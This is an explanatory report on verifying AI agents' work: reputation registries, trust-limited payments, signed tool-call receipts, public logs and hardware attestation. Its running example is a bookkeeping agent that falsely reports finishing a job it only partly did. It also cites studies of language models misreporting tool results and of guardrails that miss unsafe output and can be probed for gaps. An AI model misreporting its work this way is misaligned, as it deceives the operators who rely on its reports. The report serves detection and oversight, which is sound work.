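The Ethereum standard *ERC-8004* makes ratings public in a common format and leaves others to build scoring systems on top. Callers were never meant to rely on the raw average, and the standard warns that unfiltered results are open to Sybil attacks. In an early forum discussion, one participant reasoned that nobody would base a decision on a single rating, and that users would always combine ratings and weight them by who gave them.

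The deployed summary function requires the user to name the reviewers whose ratings it should count, so the purchasing company could count only ratings from its auditor and a few trading partners. This is a fair answer to part of the study, which measures much of the damage on unfiltered scores. Some services already filter in other ways. Quicknode's explorer counts only ratings between 0 and 100 that have a tag that looks like a score. This filter would drop the mistaken 5,000 from the example above but keep a fake 100.

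Xiong and colleagues reply that the expected systems for judging reviewers don't exist yet, and that any outside scoring service has to start from the same unreliable ratings. A company that counts only reviewers it knows will also have no score for most agents.

Filtering by reviewer also creates a privacy problem. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* notes that anyone can list all of a reviewer's ratings of an agent and link them. If the purchasing company rated its suppliers' agents under a recognisable account, competitors could learn whom it deals with and how often. Independent monitoring services might avoid this, since they have no trading relationships to hide. Davide Crapis, one of the standard's authors, described such services in February 2026, according to RNWY.

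The study recommends changes to the standard. Each tag would have a fixed unit and range, and the summary would use a median or a mean that drops extreme values. The registry would limit how much one reviewer can count, because one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Every rating would have to point to a verifiable payment or task, or at least carry a label showing whether it does. Raters might have to put up a deposit that they could lose in a dispute, or their ratings might be weighted by how much they had paid. The registry would also cap the combined influence of accounts that share a funder.

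Xiong and colleagues shared their findings with the Ethereum team and took its feedback into account, but they have not built or tested these changes. Some would have drawbacks. A required deposit could deter honest customers with small jobs, and a cap on each funding group could count thousands of strangers who use one exchange as a single reviewer.

### Limiting losses through trust links

Registration has continued to grow. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of agent identities in blockchain-based markets at more than 550,000 by October 2026. Its system replaces a single public score with a limit on how much money honest agents can have at risk, no matter how many fake identities a fraudster creates.

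In AgentValve, each link between agents has a limit on how much money one trusts the other with. A payment goes through only if a chain of links connects the payer to the recipient and every link has enough room for the payment. Suppose the purchasing company's agent trusts an accountants' association with up to $100, and the association trusts the bookkeeping agent with up to $60. The purchasing agent can then pay the bookkeeping agent up to $60 by that route. If it pays $40, the system reserves $40 on both links, leaving $60 on the first and $20 on the second. Positive or neutral feedback from the payer frees the reserved amount for later payments, while negative feedback uses it up permanently.

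A fraudster can open 10,000 accounts and let them trust one another without limit. But money from an honest agent can only reach those accounts over a link that some honest agent extended to one of them. This gives the bound

*total at risk* ≤ Σ *c*(*u*, *v*),

where the sum runs over all links from an honest agent *u* to a dishonest agent *v*, and *c*(*u*, *v*) is the limit on that link. If two honest agents have each trusted one of the fraudster's accounts with $10, then honest payers can have at most $20 at risk at any time.

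Similar ideas predate AI agents. Zhang and colleagues build on Bazaar, which was designed to limit fraud in centrally run online marketplaces. Bazaar also reserves trust along a path and uses it up when a buyer reports fraud. SumUp applied trust links to online voting, and Ostra used them against unwanted messages.

The feedback rule could also let a dishonest buyer use up the trust between honest agents by complaining falsely. AgentValve therefore gives a buyer capacity to route payments through honest agents only after the buyer has paid an honest seller and rated that payment positively. It also limits each path to *H* links. Zhang and colleagues prove that false complaints can destroy at most *H* − 1 times what dishonest buyers have paid honest sellers. With a limit of four links, that is at most $3 of trust for every $1 paid.

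Tests of a prototype used a network derived from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026 and artificial workloads. With up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed within the bound. Workloads designed to use up trust reached but did not exceed their predicted limit. Approving a common payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21, which is acceptable for a $40 job but high for the sub-dollar payments many agents receive.

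These guarantees depend on a starting set of honest agents, called TrustRoots, which hold the first trust links. Someone has to choose them, much as a company has to choose whose certification of a server it will accept. A new provider can obtain its first link by paying a TrustRoot a fee, so a fraudster can buy some trust. The system also assumes that the blockchain is secure and that honest clients settle their feedback on time.

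AgentValve also relies on payers to recognise bad work. If the purchasing agent accepts "done, 3 mismatches" as true and reports that it is satisfied, a bookkeeping firm that checked only 20 invoices gets its reserved trust back. The purchasing company would need evidence about that particular job to complain with good reason.

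## Keeping signed receipts of each call

To complain about "done, 3 mismatches", the purchasing company has to show what it asked for and what came back. The bookkeeping firm could object that someone edited the company's logs, but a signed receipt is harder to dismiss. How much harder depends mostly on who signed it, since anyone with the signing key can forge a receipt.

### A receipt for the invoice job

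There is no standard format for these receipts yet, but xkumakichi (2026), in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, describes one in enough detail to fill in. In this draft the "caller" hands over a job and the "agent" carries it out, so the purchasing company is the caller here and the bookkeeping agent is the agent. The receipt would look roughly like this:

| Field | Value for the invoice job | Meaning |
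|---|---|---|
| formatVersion | 1 | Which version of the rules applies |
| agentDid | did:web:bookkeeper.example | An identifier that leads to the bookkeeping firm's public key |
| callerDid | did:web:purchaser.example | The same for the purchasing company |
| toolName | check_invoices | A label for the tool |
| taskHash | SHA-256 hash of the request | Fixes the 200 invoices and the address for the notice |
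| resultHash | SHA-256 hash of "done, 3 mismatches" | Fixes the reply |
| success | true | The call met the bookkeeping agent's own criterion for success |
| latencyMs | 21400 | Duration in milliseconds |
| failureType | (empty) | After a failure: timeout, validation or error |
| timestamp | 2026-12-01T10:15:42.318Z | Time of completion by the bookkeeping agent's clock |
| signature | 128 characters | Made with the bookkeeping firm's private key |
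| callerSignature | 128 characters, optional | Made with the purchasing company's private key |

The two hashes are useful only to someone who still has the invoices and the reply, so both firms need to keep the originals. They also need to hash exactly the same bytes. The reply "done, 3 mismatches" is 18 bytes long, but a program that stores it with quotation marks would hash 20 bytes and get a different result. The draft therefore says to hash text without the quotation marks and to convert structured data to a standard form first, as A2A does with its Agent Cards.

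To check the receipt, a verifier goes through these steps:

1. Take the ten fields from the version to the timestamp and put them into the standard form. This recreates the text that the bookkeeping agent signed.
2. Find the bookkeeping firm's public key through its identifier, and check the signature.
3. If the caller also signed, check that signature with the purchasing company's key.
4. Reject the receipt if either signature fails. Also reject it if a hash is too short or if the receipt combines success with a failure type, even when the signatures are valid.

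The purchasing company can then hash its own copies of the invoices and the reply and compare the results with the two hashes in the receipt. If they match, the bookkeeping firm can't credibly claim later that it received only 190 invoices. The receipt still doesn't show that the agent checked all 200.

The XAIP format has no field for a nonce, so an old receipt could pass for a new one. xkumakichi recommends rejecting duplicates and receipts that are too old. But the bookkeeping agent sets the timestamp itself, so anyone who needs a reliable time has to get it from an outside time-stamping service.

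### Shared keys and public keys

Some systems protect their receipts with an HMAC, a code that software computes from the record and a secret key *K*:

code = HMAC(*K*, record).

A verifier checks the code by computing it again with the same key, so anyone who can check a code can also make one. If the two firms shared *K*, the purchasing company could be sure that a code came from the bookkeeping firm, because it would know it hadn't made the code itself. But an arbitrator, even with a copy of *K*, would learn only that one of the two firms had made the code.

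A public-key signature can convince the arbitrator too, because only the bookkeeping firm holds the private key. Signing takes little extra time. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) reports that encrypting, signing and filing one receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, excluding network delays.

### Receipts from the caller's own software

An HMAC is good enough when the same party makes and checks the receipt. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, uses one in NabaOS, a system that catches language models misreporting what their tools returned. The runtime (the program that runs the agent) makes each tool call for the model and writes a receipt with the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, a few extracted facts, the time and the duration. The model never gets the HMAC key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call that didn't happen.

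The model then writes its answer and labels each claim by its source, such as direct tool output or its own inference. Basu adapted these categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy. The runtime looks up the receipt behind each claim and compares the two. If the bookkeeping tool returned three mismatches and the purchasing agent tells its operator there were none, the claim won't match the receipt. Depending on the model, 85% to 92% of answers included the labels. NabaOS treats unlabeled answers as having no evidence behind them.

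The HMAC formula that Basu prints covers the receipt's ID, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, but leaves out the number of results and the extracted facts. Basu nevertheless claims that changing the number of results would invalidate the HMAC. If the formula is used as printed, someone with access to the stored receipts could change that number from 3 to 0 without detection, unless the operator had also kept the full output.

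To test the system, Basu built 1,800 synthetic scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were clean and 1,200 contained an inserted error, with equal numbers of six types. The other methods in the comparison looked mainly at the text of the answer:

| Method | Errors detected | False alarms | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| NabaOS receipts | 91% | 4% | 12 ms |
| A classifier trained on features of the answer | 68% | 10% | 50 ms |
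| Comparing claims with the tool output by similarity | 52% | 18% | 1–2 s |
| Asking the model twice | 45% | 12% | 3–5 s |
| Pattern-matching rules | 35% | 8% | 2 ms |

NabaOS was best at detecting invented tool calls (94.2%) and false claims that a search had found nothing (91.3%). It detected 89.1% of wrong facts, 87.6% of wrong counts and 82.3% of inferences presented as fact. Its lowest rate was 78.4%, for invented web sources, which it had to check by fetching the pages again. These six rates average about 87%, and the types were equally common, so the overall figure of 91% may be a few points too high. The lead over the other methods is large either way. It is less clear how well the results carry over to real use, because the tools were simulated and NabaOS was designed to catch these types of error.

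More importantly for the purchasing company, NabaOS can't detect when a tool returns false data. If the bookkeeping firm guesses "3 mismatches", the runtime still writes a valid receipt. The purchasing agent repeats the guess accurately, and NabaOS may mark the claim "Fully Verified". In the benchmark, 98.7% of claims with that mark were correct, and most of the incorrect ones came from errors in the tool's output. But the simulated tools were mostly right, so this figure is little evidence of how well the mark would hold up with a dishonest supplier.

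Also, only the purchasing company's side can trust NabaOS receipts. Its operator has the key and could write a receipt for a call that never took place, so the bookkeeping firm has no reason to accept one as evidence.

A model can also attach a genuine record to the wrong claim. The purchasing agent might report "no mismatches" and cite a record from last month's job. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) address this by combining the exact words of the claim, the passage it relies on, the version of the source, and the sequence of steps that led to the answer in one hash. Their checks caught 1,275 of the 1,280 swaps they made between claims, runs and sources. When the citation and the log were stored separately, checks caught only 18% of claims that had moved between answers, and giving both the same run number raised this to 23%.

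Hu and colleagues assume the recording software is honest. A valid receipt in their system also doesn't show that the source supports the claim. In one test, a simple rule that looked for shared words accepted all 16 claims designed to fool it. A stricter checker still wrongly accepted about 7% of unsupported claims.

### Receipts compared with zero-knowledge proofs

Basu argues that receipts suit interactive agents better than zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing private data. His first two reasons are speed and hardware. One proof system for agents needed minutes per query, and another was thousands of times slower than running the model. Both usually required specialised graphics processors, whereas NabaOS runs on any machine.

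His third reason is that this kind of proof shows that the model ran correctly, but a model can do that and still give a false answer. If the purchasing agent's model misreads "3 mismatches" as "no mismatches", a proof would confirm that this model produced that answer, but a receipt would expose the mistake.

This seems right for a personal assistant, whose user rarely worries that someone has secretly replaced the model. It is less convincing between two companies, because the purchasing company may well worry that the bookkeeping firm advertises one model and runs a cheaper one, and it can't check this with its own receipts. NabaOS also needs little computation partly because it assumes an honest runtime, while a zero-knowledge proof is meant to convince people who don't trust the party that made it. The proof checks whether a given model produced an output, and NabaOS checks whether the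 claims in that output match the tool records. Basu points out that an operator could use both.

### Receipts from a proxy

If the agent's own software might be compromised, a separate program called a proxy can write the receipts. The proxy passes messages between the agent and the tool server, so it can read every request and reply. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes an open-source proxy for MCP that signs a receipt for each call. This proxy keeps the private key in its own process and removes signing keys from the settings it passes to the tool server.

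Epistemic Guard sorts calls into four outcomes and records them mainly in two yes/no fields:

| Outcome | What the proxy sees | Executed | OK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | A normal result | Yes | Yes |
| Failed | A result with MCP's error flag | Yes | No |
| Rejected | An error from before the tool ran, such as an invalid argument | No | No |
| Interrupted | The server crashes or closes the connection during the call | Yes | No |

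The difference between a rejected call and an interrupted one matters when the agent decides whether to retry. Retrying is safe after a rejected call because the bookkeeping tool hasn't sent the payment notice, but it may not be after an interrupted call, when the notice may already have gone out. The proxy can't detect how far the tool got, so as a precaution it marks the call as executed and adds a crash code. It treats non-standard error messages the same way, so it will sometimes label a call as failed when the server actually rejected it.

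Maxwell tested ten calls of each kind, and the proxy classified all 40 correctly. The system also rejected all 200 altered receipts. A second part of Epistemic Guard compares the agent's final answer with the receipts. In 60 live runs, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 correct answers. Some false alarms came from unfamiliar tool names, and others from truthful sentences of the form "attempted X, but failed". Maxwell accepts this trade-off because a false alarm causes one retry, while a missed unsupported claim can end up in the agent's memory.

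The current version works with tool servers that run on the caller's own machine. For a hosted service like the bookkeeping firm's, the caller would need a local bridge or a recorder inside its own program. The proxy also has access only to what the server returns, so a server that falsely reports success still gets a validly signed receipt, as Maxwell acknowledges.

How much an outsider can trust a proxy's signature depends on how independent the proxy's operator is. If the purchasing company runs the proxy, it can still put whatever it likes in the receipts, and the bookkeeping firm can still dispute them. A proxy run by a third party would be more persuasive. Figuera found in May 2026 that one project, Pipelock, had this on its roadmap but hadn't released it.

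### Receipts from the remote server

The bookkeeping firm knows what it received and what it sent back, so it could sign the receipt itself. Figuera's protocol, Sello, works this way:

1. The purchasing agent presents an access token that contains its owner's public encryption key.
2. The bookkeeping server checks the token and does the job, or refuses it.
3. It writes a receipt with hashes of the input and output, the status and the time.
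4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it and publishes it in a public log.
5. The owner searches the log for receipts that belong to the token, checks their signatures and decrypts them.

A finished receipt is 467 bytes, and the owner can check it in about 0.28 milliseconds. Figuera designed the protocol to protect owners from their own agents and from the companies that host those agents. If the purchasing company rented its agent from a cloud provider, the provider could edit the agent's logs but couldn't forge the bookkeeping firm's signature.

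Sello helps less when the owner distrusts the bookkeeping firm itself, because the firm can sign a false reply as easily as a true one. The firm could also sign the same event twice with different times, so that one job looks like two. But an arbitrator can still see from the signed receipt which request the firm acknowledged and which reply it gave, and the firm can't change its account later. If someone repeats the comparison and finds five mismatches, the receipt shows that the firm reported something else.

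The main obstacle is that services have little reason to provide receipts. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. He suggests that regulators could require receipts, payment systems could require them for settlement, or customers might pay more to services that provide them.

### Receipts that both parties sign

XAIP lets the caller add its own signature to the agent's. The bookkeeping agent sends the finished text of the receipt to the purchasing company's signing software, which returns a signature without revealing its private key. Before signing, the software should check that the receipt names the right caller and tool, and that the request hash matches one computed from its own copy of the request. Without these checks, the second signature doesn't help confirm that the receipt is correct.

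With both signatures, either firm can show an outsider that the other accepted the same record. The dispute over 200 or 190 invoices would come up before anyone signed, while both sides still have the files at hand. If the purchasing company disagrees with the record, it can refuse to sign, leaving only the bookkeeping firm's signature on the receipt. xkumakichi warns against treating receipts with one signature as equal to those with two, because an agent could invent any number of jobs and sign the receipts itself.

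The caller's signature doesn't mean that the result is correct, or even that the caller looked at it. Two dishonest parties can also sign for a job that never took place. This limits how useful co-signed receipts could be for public ratings, because a fraudster who controls both the agent and its supposed customers can sign as each of them.

Signet, another receipt project, has also added a form of signing by both sides, in which the MCP server signs its responses with its own key. Figuera considers Signet the closest existing system to Sello.

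### The Acta and XAIP drafts

XAIP records how a call ended. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes Acta, which mainly records whether a policy allowed the call. A proxy usually writes the Acta receipt, and the result can be "allow", "deny", "rate_limit" or "require_approval".

| | Acta (August 2026) | XAIP (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Required content | Receipt type, time, issuer, tool and decision | Version, both parties, tool, two hashes, success, duration, failure type and time |
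| Hashes of input and output | Optional | Required |
| Privacy | No raw prompts or arguments; can reveal one field at a time | Hashes in place of inputs and outputs |
| Signatures | One issuer | The agent, and optionally the caller |
| Link to the previous receipt | Optional | None |

An Acta receipt marked "allow" shows that the policy permitted the call. Farley stresses that it is not evidence that the tool ran. Proving that requires a second receipt, which the issuer writes after the call returns.

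XAIP's privacy is weak for short replies. A competitor who obtained the invoice receipt and knew the usual wording could hash "done, 0 mismatches", "done, 1 mismatches" and so on up to 200, and would find the match within 201 attempts. Acta has an optional mode that makes such guessing impractical, in which the issuer combines each field with its own random value of at least 16 bytes before hashing it. The holder can reveal one field to an auditor by handing over that field and its random value, and the other fields stay hidden. But Acta also allows an optional preview of the first 256 characters of an input or output, which would reveal all of a reply this short.

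Acta has no equivalent of XAIP's caller signature, but it lets an outside authority sign a supporting claim, for instance that the customer had the right to share the data. Farley says that a reader should count such a claim as independent only after getting the authority's key from another source and confirming that someone other than the receipt's issuer controls it. The key for the receipt itself must also come from outside the receipt, for the same reason that a client shouldn't rely on a key address in an A2A Agent Card. Farley added this rule after a public test of an earlier version exposed the problem.

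Acta and XAIP are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops many internet standards. Neither is an adopted standard. Unless renewed, XAIP expires on 3 January 2027 and Acta on 2 March. Farley lists eleven related software projects for Acta, eight of them from his own organisation.

### Deleted receipts and hash chains

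Checking a receipt doesn't reveal whether other receipts are missing. If the bookkeeping firm did five jobs for the purchasing company but shows an auditor only four receipts, all four signatures can still be valid.

A hash chain makes some deletions visible. Each new receipt contains the hash of the one before it, so if someone removes receipt 3, the hash in receipt 4 no longer matches the receipt now before it. Microsoft's *Offline-Verifiable Decision Receipts*, a tutorial for its agent software, includes a program that checks these links without a network connection and reports where a chain breaks.

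Deleting the last receipt doesn't break the chain, although Microsoft states that deleting a receipt does. If the bookkeeping firm removes receipt 5, the links between receipts 1 to 4 stay intact. Farley considers this the most important omission to guard against, because the receipt a firm wants to hide is usually the most recent. A firm that holds the signing key can also remove receipt 3, then write and sign new versions of 4 and 5. Only someone who had kept one of the old versions would notice.

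The solution in both cases is to give someone else a record of the chain's length. For example, the bookkeeping firm could send the purchasing company a signed statement every Friday with the number of receipts and the hash of the last one. The firm could then no longer pass off four receipts as the full set of five. If the firm kept the statement only on its own servers, it could delete that too. Even with this safeguard, the firm might show two customers different histories, and neither would find out unless they compared their statements.

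### Public logs and SCITT

Public logs deal with this last problem by showing everyone the same list. The log's software hashes each entry, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until a single "root" hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove that a receipt is in a log of eight entries, the operator supplies three other hashes, from which anyone can recompute the root. A log of a million entries requires 20. Changing or deleting an old entry would change the root, and independent witnesses sign each root so that the operator can't quietly replace it.

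A log also provides a timestamp that the signer doesn't control. If a thief steals the bookkeeping firm's key in June, he can date a forged receipt to March, but the log will show that it arrived in June. Sello therefore uses the log's timestamp to decide which receipts to reject after a key is revoked.

The IETF's work on such logs is called SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues set out its basic design in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. A log must never change, delete or reorder its entries, and it must show everyone the same sequence. SCITT uses "receipt" to mean the log's signed proof that it has registered a statement, whereas a receipt in this report's sense would be the statement itself.

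According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page, the design became a Proposed Standard in June 2026. In late November, a companion document on the software interface was with the editors for publication, and another on one format for the log's proofs was due for discussion on 17 December. Many of the 39 related documents listed on the page would apply SCITT to the actions of AI agents, but these are individual drafts that the working group has not adopted. The published standard deals with software supply chains, though it is also intended to work for other kinds of statement.

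Birkholz and colleagues note that registration proves who issued a statement, but not that the statement is true. They also note that an issuer can register some statements and hold back others, and they advise people to reject any statement that comes without proof of registration. This would stop the bookkeeping firm from relying on an unregistered receipt in a dispute, but wouldn't force it to register an embarrassing one.

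Retrieving every matching receipt from a log is a separate problem. Figuera describes a log operator who returns ten receipts when there are twenty. All ten pass every check, and the owner has no sign that the others exist. The owner could download the whole log and search it, or use several logs run by different operators. The log operator could also sign a statement that the results are complete, but Sello doesn't yet support this.

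### Calls that nobody recorded

Chains and logs can only protect receipts that someone wrote. For its own calls, the purchasing company can easily compare the requests its client software sent with the receipts that came back, and ask about any that are missing.

An owner who can't trust the agent's own list is in a weaker position, because an agent that avoids every service that issues receipts leaves the same empty log as one that did nothing. Figuera suggests that a few chosen services could publish a signal at regular intervals during each session, so that a missing signal would be suspicious. He hasn't built this, and notes that whoever runs the agent could block the signals too.

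Finding out about calls that the remote party made, or should have made, is harder still. If the bookkeeping agent looked up suppliers in an outside register that signed a receipt for each lookup, counting the receipts would show whether it had made 200 lookups or only 20. Under Sello, the purchasing company could find these receipts only if the bookkeeping agent had passed its access token on to the register. If the firm uses its own copy of the register, no outside party sees the lookups, so none can sign receipts for them.

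## Checking which software ran, through hardware attestation

The purchasing company wouldn't need to count register lookups if it knew that the program behind the reply always checks every invoice. The bookkeeping firm's signature can't show this, because the firm can use its key with any program. The evidence has to be signed with a key that the firm doesn't control.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) has such a key, which the chip maker or cloud company protects. A TEE is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. It uses the key to sign an attestation, a statement of which software it loaded. TEEs predate AI agents. Phones use them for biometric log-ins, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing", as Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) note in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*.

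### The steps of an attestation

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, an informational document from the IETF, give names to the parties. The attester is the machine that has to prove its state, the verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party acts on the verdict. In the invoice job, the bookkeeping firm's server is the attester and the purchasing company is the relying party. The verifier could be an outside service or the purchasing company's own software. The process goes roughly like this:

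1. The bookkeeping firm starts its program inside the TEE. One common form is a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's entire memory with keys that it manages itself, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data, according to *OpenPcc* (2026), a proposal for an open confidential AI service.
2. While loading the program, the TEE computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
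3. The purchasing company sends a nonce.
4. The TEE signs a statement that contains the measurement, the nonce and a small amount of other data that the program supplies.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the public key of the chip maker or cloud company and confirms that the nonce is the right one. It then compares the measurement with a reference value, the measurement that the approved program should have.
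6. The purchasing company decides whether to send the invoices. Birkholz and colleagues stress that trust is a choice, so the company may still refuse a machine that passed every check, for instance because it wants a newer version of the program.

The verifier relies on others for an endorsement and a reference value. The endorsement usually comes from the chip maker, for example as a certificate showing that a given key belongs to a genuine processor. If the reference value comes only from the bookkeeping firm, the comparison shows only that the firm is running the software it says it is running.

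The evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the bookkeeping firm sends its evidence to a verifier and shows the result to its customers. The same result can serve hundreds of customers, but each has to decide how old a result it will accept. In the background-check model, the customer receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier of its own choice, though the evidence may reveal details of the firm's machine.

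A nonce is one of three ways RFC 9334 allows to show that evidence is recent. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) lists the other two: timestamps from synchronised clocks, and epoch identifiers, which mark a shared period of time.

A real server also loads its software in stages, and each stage has to measure the next one before starting it. In the example from RFC 9334, code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the operating system, and that program measures the operating system's core. If one stage skips its measurement, the verifier can't tell what ran after it. AI services often also need evidence from a second chip, because the model runs on a graphics processor (GPU) with its own attestation.

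### Tying one reply to one program

An attestation made when the server started shows that the right program was in memory, but not that it produced "done, 3 mismatches". Jin and colleagues describe how to add the reply. Let *f* be the program, *x* the input, *r* the reply and *m* the measurement of *f*. After finishing the job, the program computes

*d* = H(*x* ‖ *r*)

and passes *d* to the TEE, which signs it together with the measurement:

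σ = Sign(platform key, *m* ‖ *d*).

The purchasing company checks the signature, compares *m* with the reference value, and recomputes *d* from its own copies of the invoices and the reply. If all three checks pass, the approved program received these 200 invoices and returned this reply. An arbitrator with the same files can repeat the checks later without contacting either firm.

This only works if someone has read the program and confirmed that *d* comes from the input it processed and the output it computed. The TEE computes *m* itself, but it signs whatever *d* the program gives it. The bookkeeping firm could write a program that takes a reply typed by an employee and passes on the hash of that reply. The attestation would have a valid signature and a correct measurement, even though the program never made the comparison with the register. This can't be detected from the measurement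 alone, because the measurement is only a hash.

Publishing the source code is the most direct solution. Outsiders also need enough instructions to build the same program, byte for byte, so that they can connect the code they read with the measurement in the attestation. *OpenPcc* calls this a reproducible build. A firm that wants to keep its code secret could instead show it to an auditor, who signs the reference value. Its customers would have to trust the auditor's reading of the code, much as they would with a certified tool server.

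The formula above also lacks a nonce, so if the purchasing company sent the same invoices twice, the firm could reuse its first reply and attestation. Putting a nonce in the request prevents this because the nonce then becomes part of *x*.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues used this method to show that an agent's guardrail ran, which is a narrower claim than that the agent did its job correctly. A guardrail is software that checks an agent's inputs, replies or tool calls and blocks unsafe ones. Many developers advertise one, but a user who talks to the agent over the internet can't tell whether it is running. In their system, Proof-of-Guardrail, a public program contains the guardrail and handles all messages to and from the agent. The TEE measures this program first. The developer's agent is added afterwards as a private input, so its prompts stay secret.

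The test ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent using the model GPT-5.1, on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) form of TEE. The two guardrails tested were Llama Guard 3, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which searches the web to check factual claims. The agent was also available on the messaging service Telegram, where other users could ask it for a proof in the chat.

| Step | In the TEE | Without the TEE | Increase |
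|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Agent's reply in that test | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Agent's reply in that test | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |

Making a proof took another 98 ms, and checking one took the user about 5 ms. These delays are small for a chat and matter even less for a job like the invoices, where the customer may not need the answer for an hour.

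The price is more of an obstacle. The machine with the TEE cost $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary machine that can run the same agent. Over a 30-day month, that is $138 against $7.50. Most of the difference comes from memory, because a Nitro enclave has to keep everything in memory, including its operating system. A company that already rents larger machines would presumably see a much smaller increase.

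Jin and colleagues also simulated tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the agent's reply in another 100. The checks caught every change. Hashes and signatures should catch all such changes, so the result mostly suggests that the software performs the checks properly.

The guardrails themselves did much worse. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe texts that the guardrail flags. Llama Guard's precision on unsafe content was 0.59 and its recall 0.54. The F1 score combines the two:

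F1 = 2 × (0.59 × 0.54) / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56.

The guardrail therefore missed 46% of the unsafe texts, and a user would have received a valid proof with each of them. A dishonest developer can also study a public guardrail to find unsafe replies that it lets through. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the proof as evidence of safety. They suggest that users ask for guardrails that researchers have tested and the wider community recommends, since few users will judge the code themselves.

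Another gap in the experiment is that Llama Guard didn't run inside the enclave. The program sent each text to it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers. The attestation shows that the program contacted OpenRouter and acted on the answer, but not which model gave that answer. The same applies to GPT-5.1. The public code shows which outside services the program uses, and it can require a particular certificate from each so that an impostor can't answer. Jin and colleagues let users decide whether to trust those services.

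The bookkeeping firm could divide its software in the same way. A public program would go through the invoices one at a time and look up each supplier, while the firm's prompts for reading blurred or unusual invoices stayed private. A valid attestation would then show that the agent didn't just check 20 invoices and guess the rest, provided the private part can't interfere with the public one. Jin and colleagues warn of such interference because their TEE doesn't measure the developer's agent. They address it by letting the developer supply only prompts, not executable code.

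### Sokolov's combined record

Sokolov starts from a signed record of an agent's action, similar to the receipts already described. The record identifies the person or policy that authorised the action and lists the inputs, the tool calls and the outcome. He compares it to a plane crew's logbook. Even when an honest crew keeps an excellent logbook, an investigator also wants the flight recorder, which someone else built and sealed. The signed record has the same weakness as the logbook, because everything in it comes from software that the operator could have replaced.

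For the flight recorder's role, he uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component with registers that accumulate measurements as the machine starts. If *R* is a register's current value and *h* is the hash of the next piece of software, the TPM replaces the value with

*R*′ = H(*R* ‖ *h*).

The final value depends on what the machine loaded and in what order. The TPM can sign its register values in a statement called a quote, which has room for some extra data. Sokolov fills this space with a value computed from the hash of the record's outcome and a nonce from the verifier. He also reserves one register for the measurement of the AI model, so replacing the model would change the quote.

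A reviewer gets a verdict in two parts. The action is authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate, and the machine is attested (it matches the reference values), contested (it doesn't match) or expired (the evidence is out of date). A customer would most want to know about an "authorised, contested" verdict. For example, the bookkeeping firm's record might show a properly approved job while the attestation quote shows that the firm had substituted a cheaper model.

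Sokolov ran four test cases:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| The machine is in the expected state and the nonce is new | Attested |
| The register for the model holds a different value | Contested: the signature is valid but the state doesn't match |
| Someone presents the quote from the first case again, after the verifier has sent a new nonce | Expired |
| Someone presents a forged outcome with the quote from the first case | Rejected, because the outcome doesn't fit the quote |

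The TPM in these tests was an emulator, an ordinary program running on one workstation. The results show that the method can tell the four cases apart, but not that real hardware would resist a dishonest owner. Sokolov acknowledges this, and also that he made up the action record, used a simple stand-in for a full verifier, and put a substitute value in the model's register instead of measuring an actual model file. The last shortcut matters in practice because not all operators measure the model today. Without that measurement, a quote might confirm the operating system but not which model answered.

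He also considers language models that choose their words partly at random. An outsider can't rerun such a model and expect the same text, but the quote still ties the recorded outcome to the state of the machine. The quote doesn't show that the answer was good, or that the model couldn't have given a different one.

### Omega and jobs with several agents

A job may involve more than one agent, and each may combine a model from one company, prompts from another and tools from a third. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system built to attest all of these together. Giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine would be slow and wasteful, since each machine took about 18 seconds to start in the paper's tests and a server can hold only about 500. Omega instead runs many agents in a single confidential virtual machine and is designed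 to isolate them from each other using the processor's privilege levels.

Omega saves time by measuring only what has changed. When a user first connects, Omega returns an attestation of the platform containing the user's nonce, a hash of the GPU's own attestation and a hash of a public key. The user and Omega then agree on an encryption key, so that later requests go to the machine the user checked. On an application's first run, Omega measures the agent's code, the model and the provider's policy, and stores the results. For each later request, it measures only the input, the user's policy and the result, and combines these with the stored values in one report.

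| Part attested | Time | When it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | 8.3 s | First connection |
| Model | 15.6 s | First use |
| Agent | 1.6 s | First use |
| Input and output | About 0.2 s | Every request |

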